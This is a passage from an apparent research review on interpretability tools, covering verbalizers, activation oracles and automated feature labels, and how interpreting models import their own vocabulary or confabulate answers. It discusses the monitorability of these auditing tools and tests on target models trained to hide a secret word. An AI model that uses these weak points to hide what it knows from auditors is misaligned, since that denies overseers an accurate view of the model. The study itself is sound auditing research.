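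In one version, every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, in imitation of the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to end its descriptions the same way. Reinforcement learning then removed the sentence entirely within 100 steps, about an eighth of that stage.

A second version was harder to undo because Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthaginian trade networks. After 100 steps, 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage. By the end only 2 in 1,000 did, and those showed no affection for the city; one was about a graduate of Carthage College.

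For the third version, the researchers told Claude to make false statements related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. Claude Opus 4.8 later judged how many of the trained verbalizer's claims were true of the text:

| Starting summaries | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Claims true of the text at the end |
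|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries almost caught up in reconstruction but kept producing false claims. Training raised its share of true claims only from 0.08% to 0.7%. In the ordinary NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% while reconstruction improved.

One possible explanation is that the reconstructor relied mostly on a few accurate details. Even when Claude invented everything else, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. Another is that the false claims worked as a code. If the summaries consistently described dogs as cats, the reconstructor could learn that "cat" indicates an activation for dogs, and training would not penalize the error.

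Under the second explanation, the closing remark about Carthage disappeared because it was the same for every activation and used up space without helping the reconstructor. An imported category such as "fraud" would appear with some activations and not others, so it would help with reconstruction as long as the verbalizer used it consistently, even if it was the wrong word. The experiments therefore give some assurance that training removes irrelevant opinions, but much less that it removes misleading categories.

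The Kullback–Leibler penalty used in training may also preserve the starting vocabulary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that, besides the warm start, NLA training relies on this penalty to keep the descriptions in fluent English. Such penalties discourage a model from departing from its earlier way of writing. This one should keep the verbalizer and reconstructor from developing a private language, but it would also make it harder for the verbalizer to move away from Claude's categories.

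*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a related weakness in a published NLA. The test used the NLA's own reconstructor to determine which of two descriptions better matched an activation, and treated the verbalizer's original description as the true one. The original beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against a version of itself with one claim falsified, it won only 60% of 35 comparisons, which is not clearly better than chance. Replacing "deception" with "fraud" would be a change of about this size, so reconstruction probably does little to favor the right word.

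The Qwen results may not apply directly to larger systems. The researchers trained on a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had, and their best NLA was much less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. For the Opus NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme and 24% of claims about details were true. A claim that is false of the text can still describe something in the activation, for instance if the target misread the passage. But such cases could hardly explain why the share of true claims differed tenfold between two verbalizers for the same target.

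### Choosing the vocabulary in the open

Since explainers always use some vocabulary, researchers could choose that vocabulary and publish it. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small formal language for labels. A label can specify an exact string (a symbol), a word in all its forms (a lexeme) or a group of related words (a field). For example, the lexeme "color" covers "coloring", and the field "color" covers "red" and "blue". Labels can also combine these parts or restrict them to a context, such as politics.

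Boggust and colleagues built the language by reading thousands of features on Neuronpedia. They added a component when a pattern kept recurring, and stopped when the language could describe every feature they had examined. Its categories are therefore as theory-laden as any others, but a critic can read the whole list and object to an item on it, which nobody can do with the habits of GPT-4o mini.

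The formal labels were more consistent. When the explainer saw different samples of the same feature's activity, it gave the identical label 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that use ordinary English. This alone doesn't show that the formal labels are better, since any language with fewer possible labels will produce more repeats. The labels also have to predict activity, and Boggust and colleagues conclude that the formal ones do so as well as English, but the average scores support this only against the weaker of the two English methods. The stronger one scored 0.86 on detection for GPT-2, compared with 0.81 for the formal labels, and 0.77 on purity for a Gemma model, compared with 0.58.

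People seemed to find the formal labels useful. Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to read a label, write phrases that should activate the feature, and write one near miss that shouldn't. On 9 of 12 features, the experts did at least as well with the formal labels as with English ones. One feature was active on forms of "expected to", and the explainer's English label included a note that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction. Relying on this note, one participant offered as a near miss a sentence about someone who doesn't know what "expected to" means. The sentence strongly activated the feature. The feature apparently responded to the words alone, so the explainer's note about their meaning misled the participant.

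The language makes an error like this easier to spot because the explainer has to specify whether a label concerns words or meanings. It is less effective at preventing the explainer from confusing deception with fraud, because the explainer still chooses each field's name, and both "deception" and "fraud" are acceptable.

Boggust and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o as both explainer and scorer, and the comparison between the three methods came out much the same. Because they changed the model in both roles at once and both models come from OpenAI, this doesn't show whether another company's model would choose the same fields.

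### Consensus among explainers

Kim and colleagues keep labels in ordinary English and rely on consensus instead. For DECODE, they collected labels for 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The tool breaks the labels into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each group k then receives a score:

S_k = (|E_k| − 1) / (N − 1) × (total weight of the phrases in the group)

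Here |E_k| is the number of explainers with a phrase in the group, and N is the total number of explainers, which is three. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases, so an explainer that gives more phrases doesn't count for more. The consensus score for a feature is the sum of the group scores divided by N. If each explainer gives one phrase and all three match, the consensus is 1. If two match and the third differs, the matching pair contributes ½ × 2 = 1, the third contributes nothing, and the consensus is ⅓.

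The score depends heavily on which phrases the tool treats as similar. If it grouped "deception" with "fraud", a disagreement about the category would count as agreement. Low scores are also hard to interpret because the explainers didn't all receive the same input. Llama's labels came from examples that Kim and colleagues had sampled, while the other two sets came from Neuronpedia. The choice of passages greatly affected labels in the study by van der Ben and colleagues, so some of the disagreement here may come from the input rather than the explainers.

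Three interpretability researchers used DECODE to sort the features. Each inspected a small number, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. In each researcher's results, 43% to 46% of the features were active on passages with no coherent pattern, yet the explainers had labeled all of these features. The category in such a label may come entirely from the interpreter, or from an accidental resemblance among the passages it saw.

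Automated scores often failed to catch these cases. Kim and colleagues used 233 features with reference answers to test a version of their procedure that relied on score thresholds without human judgment. This version accepted 58% of the incoherent features as well explained. The reference answers are not entirely independent of interpreting models, because a DECODE researcher settled them after reading Claude Opus 4.8's reasons for its own answers.

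Consensus can also influence the people who check it. One of the three researchers read the explainers' shared phrases before looking at the passages. The researcher first rejected the phrase "missing" for one feature because few passages seemed to fit, then noticed wording such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The same researcher reversed two other judgments in a similar way, while the two who read the passages first showed no such pattern. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion, and recommend that people look at the evidence before the consensus. But an omitted citation is a missing one, so the phrase may have helped the researcher notice a real pattern.

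### Shared truth or shared habit

When explainer models agree, they may have found the target model's category, or they may only share a habit. Suppose two explainers agree on 80 of 100 features. They could be right about all 80, or they could be right about 50 and give the same wrong label to the other 30, because both learned from similar writing to call any misleading invoice "fraud". A third explainer trained on similar writing would probably make the same 30 mistakes, so adding it wouldn't help distinguish the two cases.

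Researchers can measure how often models make the same mistakes on exam questions because the correct answers are known. The correct interpretations of an ordinary language model's features are not known, so researchers can't correct a consensus score for shared mistakes in the same way.

Disagreement between interpreting models is more informative than agreement, although two different labels can both be acceptable if one is merely broader than the other. Researchers can test the target model on passages where the labels predict different activity. Replacing the interpreter can therefore expose a category that came from the original interpreter rather than the target, if the new interpreter doesn't share it. If the findings don't change, that is weak evidence that the category belongs to the target.

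Giving an interpreting model a known habit produces clearer results than comparing two models whose habits are unknown. The Carthage experiments were informative because the researchers knew that the Carthage content came from the summaries and not from Qwen. Researchers could similarly tell one explainer to describe passages in the vocabulary of contract law and another in that of psychology. Both would read the same snippets, and a third model would score their labels. If the legal labels scored as well as the psychological ones even on features unrelated to law, the scoring method couldn't detect vocabulary that the explainer had imported.

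Some recent studies already include parts of the necessary design. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen model and a Mistral model each write labels and test the other's. Some of the test passages activate a feature with a similar direction but not the labelled feature. These passages are more likely than random text to distinguish the label "deception" from "fraud". *SAEExplainer* (2026) covers a wider range of interpreters, comparing labels from GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with labels from explainers that started as versions of the target model. Adding planted vocabularies to a comparison like this would show whether an explainer built from the target is less influenced by them than an outside model.

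## Can an interpreting model describe what it does not itself know?

If every available interpreting model lacks a category that the target model uses, swapping one interpreting model for another won't reveal that category. Their labels may even match, because they all use the same closest word. Researchers can learn more by teaching the target model something the interpreting model has never encountered, then checking whether the interpreting model reports it.

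### Answering from the text alone

Researchers have often tested verbalizers on simple facts. For example, the target reads a passage that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer is given the target's activations and asked to complete "The official currency of", with "dollar" as the correct answer. But a verbalizer could pass this test by recovering the words "United States" and supplying the currency from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) therefore asked, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, whether verbalizers convey information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it, which they call privileged information.

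They tested two methods on Llama 3.1 and Ministral, open models with 8 billion parameters each. One method was Patchscopes, and the other was a verbalizer trained on LatentQA's questions and answers. For comparison, they gave the same model the question and the original passage, without any activations. The scores are averages over six kinds of question, on topics such as currencies, athletes' sports and the makers of products:

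| | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A model given only the text did at least as well as the verbalizers, so a good score on this test is no evidence that a verbalizer reports anything beyond the passage.

Li and colleagues then checked whether verbalizers could be taking this shortcut. They trained a model to reconstruct the passage from the activations at every token, and it reproduced the text almost word for word. When given only one activation, it kept the structure but lost the specifics. For example, a team's move to Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became a move to the Emirates Stadium in the same year. An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the full reconstructions. It beat the trained verbalizer on four of the six kinds of question and fell 0.08 short on the other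 two. The activations therefore contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to succeed this way, though the experiment doesn't prove that it does.

### Invented people

A test can rule out the shortcut only if the answer is something that only the target has learned. Li and colleagues made up 72 people, gave each a country and five favorites, such as a food and a sport, and had Claude and GPT-4o write 500 biographies and interviews per person. They trained the target models, but not the verbalizers, on these texts. In one version of the dataset, called PersonaQA, the facts fit the stereotype a name suggests. In another, they shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third they invented the names and the facts outright.

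The target read "My name is" followed by a name, and the verbalizer had to state the person's country from the activations. The trained verbalizer's accuracy collapsed once the facts no longer fit the name:

| Facts taught to the target | Example | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing | 0.03 | 0.01 |
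| Invented | Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and likes Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The errors in the shuffled version show that the Llama verbalizer's answers came from stereotypes. Li and colleagues found that 94% of its answers matched the stereotypical country rather than the one the target had learned. For example, it would report Pakistan for a target that had learned France. It gave the stereotypical country more often than in the first version, where the target had actually learned that country, so the target's knowledge can't explain the high score in the first version.

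For the invented people, the verbalizer would have needed to write "Veloria", a word that was not in its training data. Li and colleagues therefore trained it on biographies from the same invented world, using a larger set of 200 people and at most ten possible answers to each question. On people left out of this training, its accuracy rose from zero to between 0.15 and 0.33, depending on the question.

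They also ran the test in reverse. The verbalizer had been trained on facts about the invented people, but the activations came from an ordinary Llama model that had not. A verbalizer that only reported what was in the activations would have scored zero. This one scored between 0.12 and 0.45, with an average of 0.27 over the six questions, slightly higher than the 0.24 it reached when the target had been trained on the facts. The comparison is rough because the reverse test used names from the verbalizer's training. But ordinary Llama had never been trained on Veloria, so the word must have come from the verbalizer.

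Some of these scores are close to chance. With ten equally common countries, a verbalizer that had learned only the list and guessed from it would be right 10% of the time, so 0.12 for countries doesn't show that it had learned where anyone was from. The 0.45 for favorite foods is harder to explain as guessing.

Patchscopes benefits from chance even more. It produces 32 answers to each question, one for every layer into which researchers can insert the activation, and the question counts as correct if any of them is right. Thirty-two independent random guesses among ten answers would include the right one 97% of the time. In the shuffled version, Patchscopes scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. Li and colleagues gave a model without activations the same number of attempts, and it scored 0.19 on both, so much of Patchscopes' score may not reflect access to the target's knowledge.

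### Was the knowledge there to read?

A verbalizer can't report a fact that is missing from the activations it receives. The targets had learned most of the invented facts. When Li and colleagues prompted one target directly, it gave the right country 86% of the time and the right board game half the time. But a model can store a fact in its weights without the fact affecting its activations at a given moment. Someone who hears "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't have to think about Brixuna's favorite sport, Zephyrball, and a model may likewise retrieve it only when the text calls for it.

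The usual check is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from activations. On the larger invented dataset, a probe scored between 0.18 and 0.38, again with at most ten possible answers. This is weak evidence that the activations contained the facts. Another reason for the low score on countries is that the target trained on this dataset had learned only 20% of them.

The choice of layers may also have mattered. Li and colleagues averaged over the first 15 of Llama's 32 layers because using all of them gave worse results in early tests. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested a different verbalizer, an activation oracle for Qwen3.6-27B. Its accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the target model and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through.

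PersonaQA therefore shows clearly that a verbalizer fills gaps with its own knowledge, and that the resulting answers look like any others. It doesn't show that a verbalizer would miss a fact that the activations strongly express.

In one of Li and colleagues' own experiments, some information that only the target had learned did reach the verbalizer's answers. The target read a description of a person that ended with "Their name is". The verbalizer had learned the same names but had linked them to different facts. Given activations from the target's last layers, it produced part of the right name up to 14% of the time, but never the full name. When the target had not learned the link either, it never produced even part of the name. Li and colleagues discount this result because the target was about to write the first name and the two models share most of their weights, so the verbalizer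 may only have finished the target's computation. Even so, the link between the description and the name came from the target.

### Familiar words, unfamiliar facts

Activation oracles have more varied training than the verbalizers Li and colleagues studied. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles could recover biographical facts that a target model had learned in training, even when those facts were absent from the text it was reading. But the oracles often failed, and Torrielli and colleagues note that PersonaQA yields few correct answers. Even a few correct answers suggest that the verbalizers' near-total failure may not be a general limit.

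The secret-word test gives stronger evidence. The oracle already knows a word such as "moon" but doesn't know that this target is hiding it. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters on twenty secret words. The oracles were right 17% to 65% of the time, compared with 5% for always naming the same word. Evidently, an oracle can report a fact it didn't know when it already knows the words needed to state it. The task may also be easier than PersonaQA, because a model trained to hint at "moon" benefits from representing the word whenever someone asks for a hint.

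When Torrielli and colleagues had each oracle score the twenty candidate words instead of answering freely, accuracy rose for every oracle and more than doubled in the best case. They explain that in free text, generic words like "secret" take probability away from the right word. The oracle's tendency to produce common words can therefore lead it to a different answer even when the activation favors "moon". A list of candidates corrects for this, but the auditor has to write it. If the list contains "deception" and "fraud" and the target uses neither category, the oracle will still pick one.

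An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help identify such cases. One oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer about a target that was hiding "blue". Asking the same question twenty times worked better, with 75% agreement on the right answer and 10% on the wrong one. This method should catch answers the oracle makes up differently each time. It would not catch the verbalizer that gave the stereotypical country 94% of the time, because a consistent bias also produces agreement.

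In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to make the source of an answer visible by using two models. The first reconstructs the passage from a single activation, without seeing any question. The second answers questions from the reconstruction, so a reader can check which model introduced a wrong date. With activations from Llama, this method scored 0.61 on questions about the passages, compared with 0.48 for a LatentQA verbalizer and 0.42 for an activation oracle.

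A smaller Qwen model did just as well as Llama at reconstructing text from Llama's activations, so this task doesn't require a copy of the target. Li and colleagues had much less success with a Ministral verbalizer trained to read Llama's activations. It scored at most 0.20 on any kind of question, and one of its answers was that paella comes from Japan, though they acknowledge that they may not have trained it adequately.

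The split doesn't solve the problem that PersonaQA raises, because the first model learns to reproduce the passage, and "My name is Mohammad Aziz" doesn't mention France. The interpreter's judgment also enters in a new place, because Zhao and colleagues reward reconstructions that preserve a passage's gist, and a Qwen model wrote the questions that define the gist.

An NLA avoids some of this ignorance because its verbalizer starts as a copy of the target. In one audit, such a copy named a concept that researchers had planted in the target. But the copying makes a PersonaQA test harder to interpret. If both models have learned that Mohammad Aziz is French, a correct answer may come from either of them. Researchers could find out which by changing the target after making the copy, for example by teaching the target that he is Spanish. If the NLA still reported that he is French, it would be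 describing its own knowledge. The copy also has to learn to write descriptions, and the experiment with false starting summaries showed that this step can introduce errors that later training does not remove.

### Chess concepts without names

In all these tests, the right answer was an existing word, but a target may also use a category that nobody has named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such categories in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned only by playing against itself.

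AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it considered worse, and searched for a direction v in its activations that could explain the preference:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a worse one. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most entries at zero. No person or language model supplied a label. Like designers of sparse autoencoders, they assumed that a concept is a direction in the activations, but they also assumed that the direction itself has few nonzero entries.

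Schut and colleagues then kept only concepts that another player could learn. The first student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions typical of the concept. It practiced on some of these positions, and they checked whether it improved on others more than a student that had practiced on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and a novelty test removed 27% of the rest. The novelty test kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction better than activations from human games could. AlphaZero produced both sets of activations, so the test shows what is unusual in human games as AlphaZero represents them, which isn't quite the same as what human players don't know.

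Four leading grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so these gains were five, three, two and one more correct answers.

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king. This would later make it worthwhile to give up the queen for lesser pieces. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move, but called AlphaZero's "clever" after seeing the analysis. This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying the solutions and two of four afterwards. The lesson on another concept, playing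 for space while behind in material, seems not to have worked. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, but rejected its move in a different puzzle afterwards.

The gains are suggestive, but the second set of puzzles may have been easier. No grandmasters practiced on ordinary AlphaZero positions for comparison, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The concepts may also be new combinations of old ones. The grandmasters discussed them in ordinary chess terms, and Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero differs from people partly in when it treats a familiar concept as relevant.

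Still, this is the best example of people learning from a network without first translating its categories into their own words. Researchers used the direction to select the positions, and AlphaZero supplied the moves, so no interpreting model had to describe anything. At least for these concepts, the result is consistent with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand most of what matters. It provides little evidence about concepts that people can't learn, because the selection favored teachable ones.

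Researchers could try the same approach with a language model's features. They would show a person passages on which feature 5231 is active and passages on which it isn't, without a label for the feature, and ask the person to sort new ones. If people sorted more accurately without the label "deception" than with it, the label would be misleading them.

### The case for new words

Examples are a slow way to communicate, and people usually coin a word for something they need to discuss often. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that interpretability researchers should coin words too. Their premise is that people and machines conceptualize the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match.

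Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit that OpenAI found in a 2017 network and that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. People may assume from the name that the network's category is the human one. A new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", would remind them that they still have to find out how the two differ. The same device would help with feature 5231, because someone who found "deception-M" in a catalog would be less likely to assume that the feature shows when a model is lying. Researchers would still have to find out what the feature represents.

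Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve, as the Platonic representation hypothesis might suggest. They reply that small changes to a prompt can still alter a model's behavior in ways people can't make sense of, and that superhuman systems will widen the gap because people can't yet do what those systems do. These points show that differences exist, but not that they affect the categories an auditor cares about. A model could be far better than people at predicting text and still share their category of deception.

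A second objection is that a long enough description in existing words can explain any concept. They largely concede this, agreeing that such a description may be possible but arguing that it would be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", people could describe a house each time, but they could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin words, but the concession makes their claim weaker than the title of their paper suggests, and compatible with Davidson's view that nobody could recognize a completely untranslatable language.

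### Coining a word inside a model

A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to Google's Gemma and trained only its embedding, so that prompts containing the word would produce one kind of response rather than another. They left the rest of the model unchanged, so it behaved exactly as before whenever the new word was absent.

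Two of the new words taught Gemma something that people can already express. One made it keep to a requested length, and the other made its answers more varied. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so after 100 guesses its chance of having guessed a randomly chosen number was only about 20%. The new word increased this chance considerably. These experiments show that a new word can teach a model a human category, but they don't extend human vocabulary.

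The third word went in the other direction. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each request, and the researchers trained the word to produce the kind Gemma scored highest. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. A person could learn from this that refusals are near the bottom of Gemma's scale, which the English word "good" would not have suggested. But the effect was small. The two kinds of response averaged 3.8 and 3.2 on Gemma's scale, which goes up to 5.

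In a later study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma to explain its new words. They had trained one of these words to make Gemma give wrong answers. Gemma described such answers as lacking completeness, coherence or meaning, although nobody had trained it on a description of the word.

They tested the descriptions by putting them in the prompt in place of the new word. For each of seven words, they measured how much of the difference between Gemma's usual responses and the training examples the word and its description each reproduced. The words reproduced 92% on average and the descriptions 83%. The descriptions could easily have failed this test, since a wrong one would not have changed Gemma's behavior in the right direction. One largely did fail. It described a word that made Gemma overuse "like", and it reproduced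 only 32% of the effect, while the word itself reproduced all of it.

Gemma answered a questionnaire about each word, and a second interpreting model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into the description. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for the "like" word, Gemini may have based its description on how often Gemma used "like" in its answers rather than on what Gemma said about the word. The same could have happened with other words. For example, if Gemma's answers were all one sentence long, Gemini could write most of the description from their length alone.

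Gemma's one-word synonyms did much worse, reproducing 25% of the effect on average for the first synonym it gave and 39% for the best. Many of them seem to come from the embeddings used to start training. The researchers initialized each new word with the embedding of "accurate" or "single". The word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for overusing "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These synonyms described the starting word at least as much as the behavior, so an auditor who trusted them would have attributed to the model a category that the researchers had put there by accident.

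Other synonyms worked on the model but made little sense to people. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe became a list of ingredients followed by "Repeat." The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer went from 37 sentences to 4. Another of Gemma's synonyms, "record", didn't shorten the answers at all.

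This problem affects any test in which one model reads what another has written. If a verbalizer wrote "lack" for an activation that stood for brevity, a related model might reconstruct the activation well even though a person would misunderstand the description. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so the experiment doesn't show how widely models share such meanings.

In the study's most unfamiliar category, which has no everyday name, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for responses to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when it had only five examples to imitate. Brevity may explain part of this difference, since 63% of the responses were also short. But when the researchers asked for responses that were both probable and full of numbers, Gemma succeeded more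 often with the new words than with examples, and only 4% of those responses were short. A model can therefore learn to use a category that its vocabulary lacked. The study measured whether Gemma could follow the word, and people still have to work out from the responses what Gemini rates as probable.

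## Can automated scores expose a wrong description?

A hypothetical feature is active only on German text. The explainer is given 40 snippets that all happen to come from German contracts, so it might label the feature "German", "contract law" or "German contract law". A scorer then tests each label on 20 passages from other German contracts and 20 random English sentences, none of which are about contracts. With each label, the scorer correctly predicts the feature's activity on all 40 passages.

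Now suppose that someone adds 10 German recipes and 10 English contracts. The table counts the correct predictions from each label.

| Passages | Feature | "German" | "Contract law" | "German contract law" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 German contracts | Active | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 random English sentences | Silent | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 German recipes | Active | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 English contracts | Silent | 10 | 0 | 10 |
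| Total out of 60 | | 60 | 40 | 50 |

Someone had to suspect that the snippets confounded language with subject before adding these passages. If a model that shares the explainer's categories chooses the test passages, it may classify contracts primarily as legal texts and never include a recipe.

Testing on random text is a poor substitute for suspecting a specific error. If one English passage in 1,000 concerns contract law, a sample of 20 random passages has only about a 2% chance of including one. Researchers would need about 3,000 passages for a 95% chance, and a single error among them would hardly lower the label's score. Even a score of 60 out of 60 is provisional, because a feature active on both German and Dutch would produce the same results.

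### High scores for inaccurate labels

The first large set of machine-written labels had this problem. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's 2023 study whose labels had all scored at least 0.8. They tested each label in two directions. First, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put them into sentences, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron was active on them. Second, the researchers searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered those passages.

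On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fit their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another. The original scores didn't help identify the better labels, since their correlation with accuracy was −0.1. However, all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and this narrow range would weaken any correlation.

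Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can score so well. OpenAI had scored each label on ten passages, five where the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The score can expose the error only if "2001" turns up in one of the random passages. If a share p of all passages contain it, the probability of that is

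1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With p at one in 1,000, the label escapes detection 99.5% of the time.

The two-way test would also have exposed "contract law" as a wrong label in the German example. Phrases that fit the label would include English ones, which don't activate the feature, and a search for activating text would find German recipes. Nobody would need to think of a rival label first. But the test still relies on a language model to decide what fits. Asked for examples of deception, GPT-3.5 might write mostly about swindlers, and a neuron for fraud would then pass as a neuron for deception. Vague labels make this worse. For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether lasagna counts. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's set contained the words "related to".

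Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified neurons that affected the model's answers. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is". The researchers replaced the values of neurons labeled as representing locations with the values those neurons take when the prompt names another country. If the neurons represent the location, the model should now name the other country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activity closely tracked the relevant words had much more effect, so the network did contain influential neurons, and the labels were a bad way to find them. But changing a single neuron was not enough on any task they tested, so part of the failure may come from studying neurons one at a time.

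### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

High scores can mislead for SAE features too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The score was the chance that the scorer ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would give 50%.

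For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, but in the smallest models the trained networks scored clearly higher. Labels scored near chance only in a control where the researchers replaced each word with fresh random noise, so that no word looked the same twice to the network.

The labels for the random networks may have been correct. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "court", and a label that names the word would be correct. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In random networks, most features responded to one token or a few, at every layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract.

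A good score is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the category in the label. Suppose the explainer had labeled the "court" feature "legal proceedings". A random network can't have learned anything about legal proceedings, so the category would have come from the explainer. The label could still score well, because most passages that contain "court" are about the law.

Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely score labels for a random network too, and measure how abstract the features are. Comparing the random network's scores with the trained network's would show when a set of high scores means little. It wouldn't identify which of the trained network's labels are wrong, because it compares averages over many features.

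### Scorers that don't need the explanation

A scorer may also do well by ignoring what it is supposed to test. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied this with text classifiers, models that sort texts into fixed categories. A language model, called the simulator, reads an explanation of how the classifier works and then predicts the classifier's answers on new texts. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct answer would therefore match the classifier 50% of the time.

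On several datasets, simulators given only the category names, with no explanation or examples, matched the classifier more than 70% of the time, so they must have shared at least 40% of its mistakes. Adding explanations changed the results very little. In one task, the classifier labeled people as dentists, physicians or surgeons from short biographies. One explanation listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as signs of a dentist, while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as signs that the person was not one. The average score was 0.712 with either explanation.

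Here the simulators made many of the classifier's mistakes without any explanation, perhaps because both models found the same texts misleading. A match on mistakes may therefore not show that an explanation has revealed something particular to the classifier, as people usually assume. A scorer and a target model that learned from similar writing could likewise agree about which passages are striking.

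Researchers had tried to prevent this by replacing the category names with codes such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues then tested an explanation that only revealed the name, by linking Class_0 to "surgeon". It beat every real method of explanation, although it contained no information about how the classifier decides. This kind of test gives high scores to explanations that help the simulator find a category it already has.

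Feature labels are probably less exposed to the problem, because a scorer can't identify which of many thousands of features it is predicting without a label, but it can choose between "dentist" and "surgeon" without an explanation. The study also tested only four simulators, which had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning step by step, and for one of them the explanations didn't produce even the small gains. Explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. That is mildly encouraging for pairs like deception and fraud, since a scorer seems to rely more on an explanation when its own guess is unreliable.

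### False claims that survive training

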